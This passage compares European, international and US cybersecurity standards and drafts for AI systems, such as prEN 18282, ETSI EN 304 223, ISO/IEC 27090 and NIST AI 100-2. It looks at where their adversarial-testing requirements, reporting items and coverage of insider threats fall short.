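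The cybersecurity standard is still a draft, prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems* (2026) gives its text as of May, and the German standards body DIN took comments until 15 July. CEN-CENELEC decided in 2025 that, to speed up its AI standards, a draft could skip the usual formal vote after a positive consultation. If prEN 18282 takes this route, comments on it, including objections to its testing requirements, will have to wait for the next version.

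Of the official texts, this draft comes closest to prescribing a method. The provider identifies the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then selects measures and tests them. Separate clauses cover poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality tests, the attacker's assumed knowledge, acceptance criteria and the events that call for testing. But the testing chapter is less than four pages long, compared with about twelve on countermeasures, so it can hardly replace the detailed procedures that researchers use. A provider may also substitute other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice.

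The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", an assumption that Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018. This definition would exclude a large change to an invoice amount. An assessor should instead choose attacks using the draft's definition of model evasion, which has no such restriction.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has already finalised its standard EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) includes systems built on deep neural networks, such as generative AI, in its scope. It is less clear whether the provider of a simple word-counting spam filter should use the standard. techUK's *ETSI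 sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* noted that a companion document on assessing conformity was still in development, so the standard was published before there was an agreed way to check compliance.

ISO/IEC 27090 followed in October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each that describes the threat, its consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. An assessor can use the standard to look for attacks that an assessment has missed, but a page per threat leaves little room for a test procedure.

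The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a US report by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. It defines common terms for attacks and attackers but does not set a pass mark.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | 2025 edition, voluntary | Neither a method nor an outcome, only terms and classes of attack |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | An outcome |
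| prEN 18282 | Draft, not yet cited under the Act when the first citation appeared in October 2026 | The steps of a method, with kinds of test and acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published in December 2025, voluntary | Baseline security requirements |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026, guidance | Advice on threats and countermeasures |

Several rows of the reporting table have no clear counterpart in these texts. Article 15 does not require providers to report performance at several attack budgets, a margin of error, success rates for repeated attempts or checks on a failed attack. None of the headings in prEN 18282 concerns these items, though its clauses on test design and acceptance criteria may touch on some of them. The two published standards and the NIST terminology do not require them to be reported either. Article 15 does require providers to declare accuracy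 figures in the instructions for use. These could include false alarms, but the false-alarm figures would be informative only if the provider measured them with the defences switched on.

The texts also divide the subject in a way that attackers can exploit. The European draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but in 2025 a US government team successfully attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack on the model. The draft's clause on composite testing is the natural place to require tests of such combinations.

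Insiders also receive little attention. ISO27001security criticises ISO/IEC 27090 for largely disregarding them, and Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties". A clerk who marks a friend's false invoices as legitimate is an employee authorised to label invoices. An assessor who tests only for outsiders should list that clerk among the excluded attackers and give the reason.
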